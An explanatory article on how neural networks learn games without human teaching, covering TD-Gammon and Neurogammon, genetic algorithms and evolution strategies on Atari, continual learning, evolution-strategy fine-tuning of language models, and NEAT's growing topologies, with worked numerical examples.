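# How neural networks learn to play games from scratch, by evolution and by reinforcement learning

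## How a network can learn a game it has not been taught

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. If the function takes a game position as input and returns a move, the network can play the game, and how well it plays depends on those numbers. Researchers have two main ways of finding good values for them without showing the network how a good player moves. Neuroevolution varies networks at random and keeps the ones that score best. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network according to the rewards that follow its moves. Together, these methods have produced players of backgammon, video games and Go. Some of these players are stronger than any human, and some play in ways that surprised experts.

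Games suit this research because a program can make a very large number of attempts without a person judging each one. As the IBM researcher Tesauro (1995) pointed out in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, board games are easy to simulate on a computer, and their rules determine both the legal moves and the winner.

### Observation, action and reward

A player learns from experience in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, such as the positions of the checkers and the roll of the dice, or the picture on a video-game screen. It then takes an action, such as moving a checker or pressing a button. This leads to a new situation in the game and a reward, which is a single number that rates what just happened. The technical terms are agent (the player), environment (everything the player acts on, including any opponent) and state (the situation of the game).

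One play of the game, from the start to the end or to a time limit, makes up an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many methods give later rewards less weight, which they do with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the only reward is 10, on the third move, the return is 8.1 when γ is 0.9 and 10 when γ is 1. A lower γ gives earlier rewards more weight relative to later ones. Only the result matters in chess and Go, so Plaat (2020) sets γ to 1 in the textbook *Learning to Play*, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

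A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, so it can choose different moves in the same position. Learning aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is averaged over many episodes because dice or a stochastic policy can make the return vary. The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, consists of the states, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the rewards and the discount factor. It assumes that the probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. As Plaat explains, the player therefore does not need to consider how the position arose.

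In all the work described below, a neural network is the policy or the main part of it. The network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve that keeps it within bounds. The first layer receives the observation as a row of numbers. The last layer gives either a preference for each possible action or a score for a position. If it gives a score, the program tries every legal move and picks the one that leads to the best score. The weights completely determine the network's behaviour, so learning means changing the weights.

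Unlike a table that lists the best move for every position, a network can learn a game without storing or visiting every position. Backgammon has an estimated 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a table, but a network may have only a few hundred or a few thousand weights. Every position shares these weights, so a change that improves the answer in one position also changes the answers in similar positions, sometimes for the worse. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski described a network that piled too many checkers on certain valuable points of the board. They traced the fault to an input unit that switched on both when a move secured a point, which is often excellent, and when a move merely changed the number of checkers on a point the player already held. The weight on that unit had grown large because of the first case, and it also raised the scores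 of moves of the second kind. The piling stopped once the two cases had separate inputs.

### Programmed rules, imitation and practice

A game program can get its skill directly from people. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined a search with an evaluation function. The search looked ahead through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation function scored each resulting position. Its designers put chess knowledge into the evaluation function. They also gave the program a library of openings and statistics from grandmaster games, so that a move grandmasters had often played could earn a bonus before the search began.

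A backgammon program cannot look far ahead, because the dice create several hundred possible continuations for each turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. It has to rely on how it evaluates the position on the board. Tesauro reported that programmers had worked with experts to turn such evaluations into formulas, but that the resulting programs had always fallen well short of the best human players.

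Tesauro first trained networks to imitate his own play. For the program Neurogammon, he played 400 games against himself and recorded the move he preferred in each position. During training, a network was given the position after his move and the position after another legal move, and its weights were adjusted so that it ranked his move higher. Learning from examples with the right answer attached is called supervised learning. Tesauro argued in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* that comparisons also suit the expert, who knows which move to play but does not think in absolute scores. The finished Neurogammon had six networks for choosing moves at different stages of the game and a seventh for decisions about doubling the stakes. It won the backgammon title at the first Computer Olympiad, in London in 1989, with five wins and no losses. According to Tesauro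 (1989) in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*, it was the first learning program to win a tournament.

A network that imitates an expert can learn the expert's mistakes, and preparing its examples takes a lot of work. Networks that Tesauro trained by comparison won 64% of 2,000 games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, but only about 42% of 400 games against Tesauro. The training pushed them to agree with him whether or not he was right, and he later noted that backgammon players had come to reject many beliefs they had once held almost unanimously. For the earlier network that piled up its checkers, Tesauro and Sejnowski assembled 3,202 positions in which Tesauro had scored some of the legal moves from −100 to +100. He could not score them all, so the training procedure skipped most of the unscored moves and gave the rest random scores that leaned towards the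 negative. Some principles of play come up constantly in ordinary games and others hardly ever, so the two researchers also had to choose and design examples that would teach the network the rare ones.

The third source of skill is trial and error. The network begins with random weights, plays badly, and changes in response to the rewards it gets, without any expert labels. A reward carries much less information than a label. A label identifies the better move in a particular position, while the result of a lost game is a single number for all the moves together and doesn't show what the network should have played instead. Tesauro and Sejnowski considered learning from consequences but chose a human teacher, because methods without one had until then been much less efficient at reaching a high level. For backgammon, that judgement held for only a few years, until Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned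 the game by playing against itself.

### What "from scratch" excludes and allows

A network learns a game from scratch when it starts from random weights and is given neither human games to imitate nor a strategy. This excludes Neurogammon. It also excludes AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because AlphaGo combined reinforcement learning with supervised learning from human play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games.

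Designers still supply a good deal to a network that has not been taught a game. They usually build in the rules. In the backgammon work, ordinary program code listed the legal moves, and the network only ranked them. Designers also decide what counts as a reward, and they choose the network's size and layout and how the position is encoded as input. As the piled-up checkers showed, the encoding alone can produce good or bad play.

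Inputs that people have computed in advance make it harder to say whether a network has been taught the game. A program can give the network only the number of checkers at each location, or it can add quantities such as the strength of a blockade or the chance that the opponent will hit an exposed checker. These features do not teach strategy outright, but someone who knows the game chose them because they matter. When Tesauro and Sejnowski removed them from the input, the share of games won against Gammontool fell from 59% for their best network to 41%. Tesauro called his later experiments "knowledge-free" only where the network received the raw board and nothing computed from it. Even then, some human choices remain in the design, so "from scratch" describes what a learner lacks at the start and does not mean that it began with nothing.

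### Credit assignment and exploration

Every method that learns from reward faces two difficulties that a pupil with a good teacher largely avoids. The first is credit assignment, which means working out which of many actions led to the result. A backgammon game between people lasts about 50 to 60 turns, and the only reward comes at the end. Some of the winner's moves were probably mistakes and some of the loser's were probably excellent, but the result gives all the winner's moves the same credit and all the loser's moves the same blame.

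Luck makes it even harder to learn from wins and losses. Tesauro and Sejnowski reported a match of 20 games in which one of their networks beat Tesauro by 11 games to 9. Tesauro reviewed the moves and found that the network had made at least one serious blunder in 9 of the games but had won 5 of those through lucky dice. The two researchers estimated that it would win 35 to 40% of games against expert or near-expert players. A learner that treated all 11 wins as evidence of good play would have strengthened the blunders along with the good moves. Averaging over many games reduces this error, because a bad move loses more often than it wins, and this is one reason why learning from reward takes so many games.

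The other difficulty is exploration. In supervised learning the examples exist before training starts, but in trial and error they depend on the current policy, which determines the positions that come up. If the policy never chooses an action, training produces no evidence about how good that action is. Plaat compares this to a person new to a neighbourhood who has found one route to the supermarket. Always taking that route is safe. Trying another takes time and may lead nowhere, but it could reveal a shorter route that saves time on every later trip. A learner has to divide its attempts between exploring and using what it has already learned, which is called exploitation. No division is right for all games, because the value of exploring depends on what is still undiscovered, and that cannot be known in advance.

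The two difficulties make each other worse. If a game gives a reward only after a particular sequence of ten actions, the learner has to find the whole sequence before it receives any reward, and then it still has to work out which of its actions were necessary.

### Two ways to use a score

Neuroevolution and reinforcement learning differ first in how they handle credit assignment. Evolution assigns credit to whole networks rather than single moves, so a network's good and bad moves are kept or discarded together. It creates a set of networks with different weights, has each play one or more complete episodes, and ranks them by total score, called fitness. It then makes new networks by slightly and randomly changing the best ones, sometimes combining two of them, and repeats the cycle. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section on evolutionary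 algorithms, describes this as a search through the space of policies, where running a policy in its environment is enough to evaluate it.

Reinforcement learning opens up the episode. It uses the order in which observations, actions and rewards occurred to decide which actions should become more likely and which less. (Many authors use the term for the whole problem of learning from reward, and then count evolution among the solutions. In the narrower sense, which contrasts it with neuroevolution, it covers methods that adjust a network by gradients, that is, by calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the network's output.)

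Suppose a network gains 5 points early in an episode and loses 2 near the end. An evolutionary method uses only the total score of 3, regardless of when the points came. A reinforcement learning method can also use the timing, making the actions that came before the gain more likely and those that came before the loss less likely. This gives it more information from the same play, but the information may be misleading, since the early actions may have set up the later loss. When a game gives no reward until it ends, the advantage shrinks, and the method has to replace the missing rewards with its own estimates of how well the game is going. An evolutionary method needs no such estimates.

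Evolution and reinforcement learning also explore differently. Evolution changes the network's weights, so a new network may behave differently throughout the episode. Reinforcement learning usually varies the network's actions while leaving its weights unchanged until the next update. Which method finds better play depends on the game.

### The corridor game

A very small game lets the reader follow both methods with exact numbers. The player starts in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. The observation is the number of the player's cell. The two actions, left and right, each move the player one cell in that direction. The only exception is moving left from cell 0, where a wall stops the player. The move still counts, but the player stays in cell 0 and earns nothing.

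Cell 0 holds a coin. When the player enters the cell, they take the coin and earn a reward of 1, and the coin reappears when they leave. Entering cell 4 earns a reward of 5 and ends the episode. Every other move earns 0. The episode also ends after 20 moves if the player has not reached cell 4.

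## Evolving the weights of a network by game score

A network that moves right in every cell of the corridor game reaches cell 4 in three moves and scores 5. A small random change to its weights might turn its choice in cell 1 from right to left and leave its other choices alone. The changed network would step into cell 0 for the coin, step back to cell 1, and repeat this until the 20 moves run out. It would enter cell 0 on each of the 10 odd-numbered moves and score 10, so it would rank above its parent and evolution would keep it. If the change turned right into left in cell 2 instead, the player would move back and forth between cells 1 and 2 and score 0, and evolution would drop that network.

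In 2017 and 2018 three research groups applied this idea to networks with millions of weights. All three changed only the weights, unlike methods such as NEAT, which also evolve the network's structure. They tested their algorithms on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The network receives the latest screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and returns a joystick action, and its fitness is the game score.

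### A genetic algorithm that only mutates

At Uber AI Labs, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, deliberately chose a very simple genetic algorithm, to find out how far the basic method would go. On Atari it ran as follows:

1. Create 1,000 networks with random weights.
2. Let each network play an episode and record its score.
3. Keep the 20 networks with the highest scores as parents and discard the others.
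4. Make each new network by picking one of the 20 parents at random, copying it, and adding a small random number to every weight.
5. Add the best network of the old generation unchanged, and go back to step 2.

The weights of a child are θ′ = θ + σε. Here θ is the list of the parent's weights, and ε is an equally long list of random numbers drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. σ sets the size of the mutation and was 0.002 in the Atari runs. Many genetic algorithms also combine the weights of two parents, but this one did not.

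A network can get a high score through luck, and copying it unchanged would waste the protected place in step 5. The researchers therefore had the ten best networks of each generation play 30 more episodes and protected the one with the highest average score.

Storing a thousand networks with over four million weights each takes a lot of memory. Such and colleagues instead stored each network as a short list of the seeds used to create it. A seed is the number that a computer's random number formula starts from, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The list contains one seed for the original random weights and one for each later mutation, so the computer can rebuild the network whenever the network has to play. For the final Atari networks, the lists took up 8,000 to 50,000 times less space than the weights.

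The study covered 13 games, with five runs per game and a billion frames of play per run. It compared the genetic algorithm with the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, described below, and with two reinforcement learning methods, DQN and A3C. DQN learns to estimate the value of each action, and A3C is a policy-gradient method. The table gives all four methods' scores on seven of the games, along with those of a random search.

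| Game | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy | DQN | A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1,164 | 4,536 | 370 | 797 | 191 |
| Venture | 488 | 969 | 760 | 163 | 23 |
| Skiing | −7,679 | −6,502 | −15,443 | −13,062 | −10,911 |
| Kangaroo | 1,099 | 3,790 | 11,200 | 7,259 | 94 |
| Asterix | 1,197 | 1,850 | 1,440 | 4,359 | 22,140 |
| Seaquest | 503 | 798 | 1,390 | 5,861 | 2,355 |
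| Enduro | 36 | 60 | 95 | 729 | −82 |

Of the 13 games, A3C scored best in four, and DQN, the evolution strategy and the genetic algorithm scored best in three each. Compared with any one of the other methods, the genetic algorithm scored higher in six games. Its scores rose in every game when it ran six times longer. These comparisons are rough, and Such and colleagues called them preliminary. The scores of the other methods came from earlier publications, without error bars. DQN had trained on only 200 million frames, and the A3C scores came from episodes that began in positions taken from human play.

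### What random search could do

In Skiing and Venture, the best of the genetic algorithm's first 1,000 random networks beat DQN's final score before any selection had taken place. Such and colleagues therefore tested whether selection and mutation contributed anything. They gave the same number of frames to a random search, which keeps drawing new random networks and reports the best one it finds. The genetic algorithm outscored random search in all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant in nine, so selection and mutation did improve the networks. But random search also beat DQN in three games, the evolution strategy in three and A3C in six.

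One of the random networks played Frostbite with apparent skill. In this game the player builds an igloo by jumping between rows of moving ice floes, and earns a large bonus for entering it when it is finished. The network jumped down four rows and back up three times, avoided the enemies, and entered the igloo as soon as it was complete, scoring 3,620. It also reached a median of 3,170 over 200 different starts, so it had not just found a sequence of moves that suited one particular start. The network was exceptional, though, since the random search's overall score for the game was 1,164.

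These results are evidence about the games and the rival methods at least as much as about evolution. If randomly drawn weights can beat a method that has trained for a week, either the game is easier than it looks or something is limiting the method. Such and colleagues concluded that in some games good policies must be fairly common near the random starting weights, and that the gradients do not lead to them. They also suggested that a network with fixed weights explores more consistently than one whose actions vary at random from step to step. A random network that tends to go up will do so in many situations, so it gets further from the start than a player that keeps changing direction at random.

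### An evolution strategy that estimates a slope

A genetic algorithm uses the scores only to decide which networks survive. The evolution strategy that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) presented in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* uses them to calculate a direction. It keeps a single central network with weights θ. In each generation it makes n copies, adds random noise σεᵢ to the weights of copy i, and lets each copy play an episode, which gives the score Fᵢ. It then computes

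g = (1/nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ

and moves the central network to θ + αg, where the learning rate α sets the length of the step. Noise that led to a high score counts heavily in the sum, so the centre moves towards the copies that did well. The copies themselves are then of no further use.

One step with a single weight shows the arithmetic. Let the weight be 0.5 and σ be 0.1. The scores are invented.

| Noise ε | Weight tried | Score F | F × ε |
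|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.60 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 0.40 | 1 | −1 |
| +0.5 | 0.55 | 3 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.45 | 2 | −1 |

The last column adds up to 4.5. Dividing by nσ, which is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, gives g = 11.25. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight increases by 0.1125, from 0.5 to 0.6125. A real network has millions of weights, and the same four scores would update all of them at once, using the noise added to each one.

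The formula works because g estimates a slope. For small σ, a copy's score is roughly F(θ) + σεF′, where F′ is the slope of the score at θ. Multiplying this by ε and dividing by σ gives F(θ)ε/σ + ε²F′. Over many draws ε averages 0 and ε² averages 1, so only F′ remains. A game score often has no useful slope, because a tiny change in a weight either leaves every move unchanged or abruptly changes one of them. But the average score of many perturbed copies varies smoothly with θ, and the evolution strategy climbs this average. It therefore tends to find weights that still score well when perturbed.

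Salimans and colleagues refined the method by always testing noise in opposite pairs, as in the table, where +1 is paired with −1. Anything that raises all the scores equally then cancels out. They also replaced the scores with their ranks. If the score of 5 in the example had been 500, g would have jumped from 11.25 to 1,248.75, and one lucky episode would have moved the weight much too far. With ranks scaled to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, g is 2.1875 in both cases. Finally, they used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero so that the noise does not become negligible beside them.

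Adding noise to the weights helps a network learn only if the noise changes how it plays. In some Atari games, the perturbed networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen. The researchers solved this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network relative to those produced by a fixed set of sample screens. This makes a new network react to small differences in the picture, so its perturbed copies try enough different actions to earn an occasional reward.

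"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" tested an evolution strategy on 51 Atari games, using a billion frames for each. Its final score was higher than A3C's published score in 23 games and lower in 28. The gaps were often large in both directions. The evolution strategy scored about 1.27 million in Atlantis against A3C's 772,000, but only 9.5 in Breakout against 552. Training took about an hour per game on 720 processors.

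### The canonical evolution strategy

The formula for g closely resembles the one that policy-gradient methods use, so the success of Salimans and colleagues might have depended on that resemblance. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested this with a "canonical" evolution strategy, a basic algorithm from the 1970s. It estimates no slope. It makes λ perturbed copies of the central network, lets each play an episode, and sorts them by score. The noise of the best μ copies then forms a weighted mean, and the noise of all the others is ignored:

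θ_new = θ + σ Σ wᵢεᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to log(μ + 0.5) − log(i)

Here i is a copy's rank, starting from 1 for the best, and the μ weights wᵢ add up to 1. In the one-weight example with μ = 2, only the copies that scored 5 and 3 count. Their wᵢ are about 0.80 and 0.20, which gives a weighted mean noise of 0.90 and moves the network's weight from 0.5 to 0.59, between the two best values tried, 0.60 and 0.55. The update has no learning rate and depends only on the order of the scores.

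The Atari network had 1.7 million weights, and each generation consisted of λ = 798 copies. The researchers tried values of μ from 10 to 400 and fixed it at 50 for all games, although the best value varied between games. With μ = 50, the best copy contributes about 8% of the mean and the fiftieth about 0.02%. The researchers did not use opposite pairs or weight decay, but kept virtual batch normalisation.

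The researchers trained three networks for each of eight games with the canonical algorithm, and three with their own version of the method of Salimans and colleagues, which they called OpenAI's algorithm. For each game, they ranked the three networks from each algorithm and compared best with best, middle with middle and worst with worst, for a total of 24 comparisons. After five hours of training on the equivalent of 800 processors, the canonical networks were significantly better in 9 comparisons, worse in 7 and tied in 8. The older algorithm did about as well overall, so the estimated slope cannot explain the earlier success. The tests don't establish which algorithm is better at any particular game, because they compared pairs of finished networks over 30 episodes each, and three runs are too few to average out the luck of training. In Pong, for example, OpenAI's algorithm reached the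 maximum score of 21 in all three runs, while the canonical algorithm averaged 21, 11.2 and −9.8.

Longer training helped the canonical algorithm significantly in 16 of the 24 cases. It also led to some peculiar solutions in Q\*bert, where one network used a bug in the game. In Seaquest and Enduro, most runs of both algorithms settled on similar mediocre play.

Seaquest puts the player in charge of a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen. The networks learned to dive to the bottom and fire left and right, occasionally hitting an enemy, but they did not respond when the oxygen ran low and soon died. In Enduro, a racing game, they kept the car in the middle of the road and accelerated, sometimes running into a car ahead and bouncing back. Both habits are easy to find and score far more than random play. To do better in Seaquest, a network would have to recognise the oxygen gauge, rise at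 the right moment and then go on fighting. A small random change to the weights is unlikely to produce all of this at once, and a change that produces only part of it, such as rising for no reason, probably lowers the score and is removed by selection. Each habit is therefore a local optimum, a solution better than everything near it but worse than something further away. One canonical run in Seaquest did escape, reaching about 2,850 points while the others stayed near 1,200 or below.

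### How evolution compares with reinforcement learning

Evolution's clearest advantage is that it spreads easily over many computers. The copies in a generation play independently, and with shared seeds each computer can reconstruct the noise that the others used. Each computer therefore only has to send out its score, a single number, whereas computers that share the work of a policy-gradient method normally exchange a gradient with one number per weight. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 11 hours on a machine with 18 processor cores, about as long as with reinforcement learning, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Evolution also saves about two thirds of the computation per episode by skipping backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that computes gradients.

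Evolution needs more play than reinforcement learning because it does not use the timing of the rewards. Salimans and colleagues needed 3 to 10 times as much game data as A3C to match its final performance on most Atari games. This matters little when a simulator can run a thousand games at once, but a great deal when each attempt takes place on a real robot. The textbook chapter *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* also describes reinforcement learning as more data-efficient, especially when a game gives rewards at every step.

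Delayed rewards can favor an evolution strategy over a policy-gradient method. A policy-gradient method's estimate from one episode contains a term for every action, and when most actions have little connection with the final result, the random error grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. The evolution strategy's estimate has one term per episode, however long the episode is. Reinforcement learning can reduce the error by discounting later rewards or by estimating values, but Salimans and colleagues pointed out that either method can distort the estimate when actions have lasting effects. To test whether the number of actions affected the evolution strategy, they trained networks to play Pong, acting on every frame or on every second, third or fourth frame. Learning took about 100 updates in each case, even though the number of decisions per game varied fourfold.

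Evolution can work with a late reward, but not with one that no copy receives. If every copy scores the same, the opposite pairs cancel and g is zero, so the central network has no direction to move in. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, the evolution strategy finished with a score of 0.

The evidence on whether evolution avoids local optima is mixed. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* describes evolution as more robust because a population searches more widely, and a genetic algorithm can jump over a region of poor weights if a mutation lands beyond it. But DQN did much better than any of the evolutionary methods in Seaquest and Enduro, which is evidence against a general rule. Such and colleagues also built a maze to mislead the learner, and it trapped the genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy, DQN and another policy-gradient method. Only a search that rewarded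 new behaviour instead of game score got through the maze.

In the maze, the evolution strategy got stuck in 8 of 10 runs at a narrow passage that the genetic algorithm passed without trouble. Such and colleagues' explanation was that a genetic algorithm keeps the one network that gets through, even if its siblings crash into the wall, whereas an evolution strategy moves its centre in a given direction only if the copies on that side do better on average. On the walking task, however, the evolution strategy reached the target score in about 100 generations, while the genetic algorithm needed about 1,500.

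Because the methods have different strengths, researchers have also combined them. The chapter describes one hybrid, evolutionary reinforcement learning, in which a population of networks evolves as usual while the computer saves every step of their play. A reinforcement learning method trains another network on these recordings, and a copy of that network regularly joins the population and competes like any other member. The added network learns from varied experience, and the population benefits from its gradient-based training.

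### Learning a new task without losing the old one

All these experiments trained a network for one unchanging game. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the task changes without warning during training. A network may be unable to learn the new task, or it may learn it and forget the old one. The researchers call the ability to learn new tasks plasticity and the ability to keep old ones stability.

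They compared an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, with three versions of PPO designed for changing tasks, and with a method that trained a population of PPO learners. Most of the tasks were small, such as balancing a pole, driving an underpowered car up a hill or crossing a room, but one set of physics puzzles required networks with over a million weights. A change of task could disturb the observations, alter the physics or reverse the meaning of the actions. Each run went through twenty tasks, or switched between two tasks ten times. They scored the trade-off by taking the return on each task at the end of its training and subtracting the return lost on it by the end of the run.

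The evolution strategy had the best trade-off in 8 of the 18 settings, by a significant margin over every reinforcement learning method. No reinforcement learning method had a comparable lead over the evolutionary ones in any setting. The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in 10 settings, but it forgot more than the evolution strategy in all 18. PPO often lost the ability to learn, and the versions designed to prevent this generally regained some of that ability but forgot more.

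To explain the pattern, Nisioti and colleagues measured the "neighbourhood" of each solution, the region of weights around it in which a network still solves the task. They made increasingly large random changes to a trained network's weights until half of the altered networks failed, and used the size of the changes at that point as the neighbourhood's width. The evolution strategy's neighbourhoods were wider than PPO's in every setting and the widest of all the methods overall. This fits how the strategy works, because raising the average score of randomly altered copies favours weights that can be changed without lowering the score much.

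Width matters because the neighbourhoods of two tasks can overlap, and a network in the overlap solves both. The researchers changed each solution by a fixed small amount and counted how many of the altered networks solved both the current task and the next one. Methods with a larger share of such networks tended to have a better trade-off, but this correlation across methods and tasks does not prove that the overlap caused the better results. The genetic algorithm's population is more spread out, so some member may already solve the new task when it arrives. Selection then spreads that member's descendants through the population, and they move out of the overlap.

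When the actions were reversed in Acrobot, where the player swings up a jointed pendulum, and in MountainCar, the hill-climbing task, the evolution strategy learned only one of the two versions. At the switch, almost all its perturbed copies got the same score, so there were almost no score differences to guide the update, as in Montezuma's Revenge. The genetic algorithm learned both versions fully. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the reinforcement learning methods got higher returns than the evolution strategy even when the task never changed. Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to good solutions that need finely tuned weights. Small changes to those weights lower the score sharply, so averaging over perturbed copies hides how good the solution is.

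### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies are now also used outside games. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* describes a four-legged robot that adapted to weaker motors and an extra load using an evolution strategy in simulation combined with simple trial and error on the robot. The most active application is fine-tuning language models, which means further training a text-producing network on a particular kind of task. Reinforcement learning is the usual method for this.

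Evolution strategies can train models with billions of weights, which once seemed out of reach because theory suggests that the number of steps can grow with the number of weights. Salimans and colleagues had already argued that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the size of the network. They noted that duplicating every input and every weight of a simple model makes the problem no harder. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 perturbed copies per generation. The task, Countdown, is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The evolution strategy beat two reinforcement learning methods on all seven models. With one model of 3 billion weights, its accuracy was 60.5%, against 32.5% for the better of the two.

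Evolution strategies are attractive partly because training without backpropagation needs much less memory. *ESSAM* (2026) uses one for mathematical reasoning for this reason. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses one because its reward depends on how a model's direct answer relates to its separate answer about its own knowledge. An evolution strategy can use such a reward without working out how much each answer contributed to it.

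Whether evolution outperforms reinforcement learning here is in dispute. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the evolution strategy code of Qiu and colleagues on two smaller models and four tasks. GRPO, one of the reinforcement learning methods in the earlier comparison, scored higher in seven of the eight cases, usually by about four percentage points or less. Both groups tested the same model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown. Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3% for the evolution strategy and at most 14.8% for GRPO, whereas Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% and 56.4%. GRPO's result was almost four times as high in the second study, so the set-up clearly has a large influence. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation, the settings or the method of evaluation may explain the difference.

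They also found that the evolution strategy damaged an existing skill. Accuracy on Countdown levelled off after about 200 updates, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the sensible continuation of a text, kept falling, to roughly 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The evolution strategy changed almost all the weights, and after 500 updates the total change was about a thousand times larger than GRPO's.

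This seems to contradict the results of Nisioti and colleagues, who regard the evidence on language models as inconclusive. The similarity between the old and new tasks may matter. Most of the control tasks paired variants of the same problem, which one set of weights could plausibly solve, while Countdown and HellaSwag have little in common. Abdi and colleagues also tracked only this one earlier skill, in one model. They used 30 copies per generation, so each update contains a lot of random error, which a larger population would reduce.

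## Evolving the structure of a network as well

The algorithms described so far adjust the weights of a network whose layout a person has chosen. The layout, or topology, consists of the network's units (also called nodes) and the connections between them. Choosing it usually takes trial and error. A network with too few nodes cannot represent good play, while one with too many makes evolution search over weights that the task does not need.

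*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) presents NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, which evolves a network's topology along with its weights. NEAT starts with the smallest networks possible and lets them grow, which keeps the number of weights to search as low as it can be. Growth may also help a network stuck at a local optimum, like the Seaquest networks whose submarines never learned to surface. Changing the weight of a new connection may improve the score when no change to the old weights does.

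### How a network grows

NEAT stores each network as a genome, a list of its nodes and connections. Each connection has a gene that records its start and end nodes, its weight, whether it is on or off, and an innovation number that identifies the gene. In the first generation, every input connects directly to every output with a random weight, and there are no hidden nodes (nodes between the inputs and outputs). A network with three inputs (nodes 1, 2 and 3) and one output (node 4) therefore starts with three genes, 1→4, 2→4 and 3→4, with innovation numbers 1 to 3.

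Most mutations only change weights, but two rarer kinds change the structure:

- Adding a connection links two nodes that had no direct connection and gives the link a random weight.
- Adding a node splits an existing connection in two. If 2→4 has a weight of −0.5, NEAT switches it off, creates node 5, and adds 2→5 with a weight of 1 and 5→4 with a weight of −0.5. The signal arrives at node 4 almost as before, so the mutation changes the network's behaviour only slightly at first.

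Every new gene gets the next unused innovation number, here 4 for 2→5 and 5 for 5→4, and its descendants inherit that number unchanged. If the same structural mutation happens twice in one generation, the matching genes get the same numbers.

### Lining up two genomes

The innovation numbers make it possible to combine two networks, which is otherwise risky. Suppose one network has three hidden nodes that do jobs A, B and C in that order, and another has the same three in the order C, B, A. A child that takes its first node from the first parent and the other two from the second gets A, B, A, so no node does job C. Networks with different topologies are even harder to match. But two genes with the same innovation number come from the same mutation, so they represent the same connection.

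The table lines up two genomes that both contain node 5. The second also contains node 6, which was added by splitting the connection 5→4. The connections come from an example by Stanley and Miikkulainen, and the weights are invented.

| Innovation number | Connection | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Kind of gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1→4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | matching |
| 2 | 2→4 | −0.5 (off) | −0.5 (off) | matching |
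| 3 | 3→4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | matching |
| 4 | 2→5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | matching |
| 5 | 5→4 | −0.1 | −0.5 (off) | matching |
| 6 | 5→6 | none | 1.0 | disjoint |
| 7 | 6→4 | none | −0.5 | disjoint |
| 8 | 1→5 | 0.6 | none | disjoint |
| 9 | 3→5 | none | 0.8 | excess |
| 10 | 1→6 | none | −0.3 | excess |

For each matching gene, the child gets one parent's version at random. It gets all the other genes from the fitter parent. The child has genes 1 to 7, 9 and 10 if parent 2 scored higher, and genes 1 to 5 and 8 if parent 1 did. If a gene is off in either parent, it has a 75% chance of being off in the child.

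A gene with no match in the other parent is disjoint if its number lies within that parent's range, and excess if its number lies beyond that range. Parent 1's numbers end at 8, so genes 9 and 10 are excess.

### Species that protect new structure

New structure often lowers a network's score at first, because evolution has not yet tuned the new weights. If every network competed with every other, selection would remove most innovations before they became useful. NEAT therefore divides the population into species of similar networks, using a compatibility distance:

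δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

E is the number of excess genes, D the number of disjoint genes, and W the average difference between the weights of matching genes. N is the number of genes in the larger genome, but it can be set to 1 if both genomes have fewer than 20 genes. The coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each term counts. In most of the original experiments they were 1, 1 and 0.4, and two networks belonged to different species if δ was above 3.

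In the example, E is 2 and D is 3. The weights of the five matching genes differ by 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, so W is 0.4. With N = 1, δ is 2 + 3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 5.16. The two parents therefore belong to different species and would rarely mate, since the original experiments set the rate of mating between species at 0.001.

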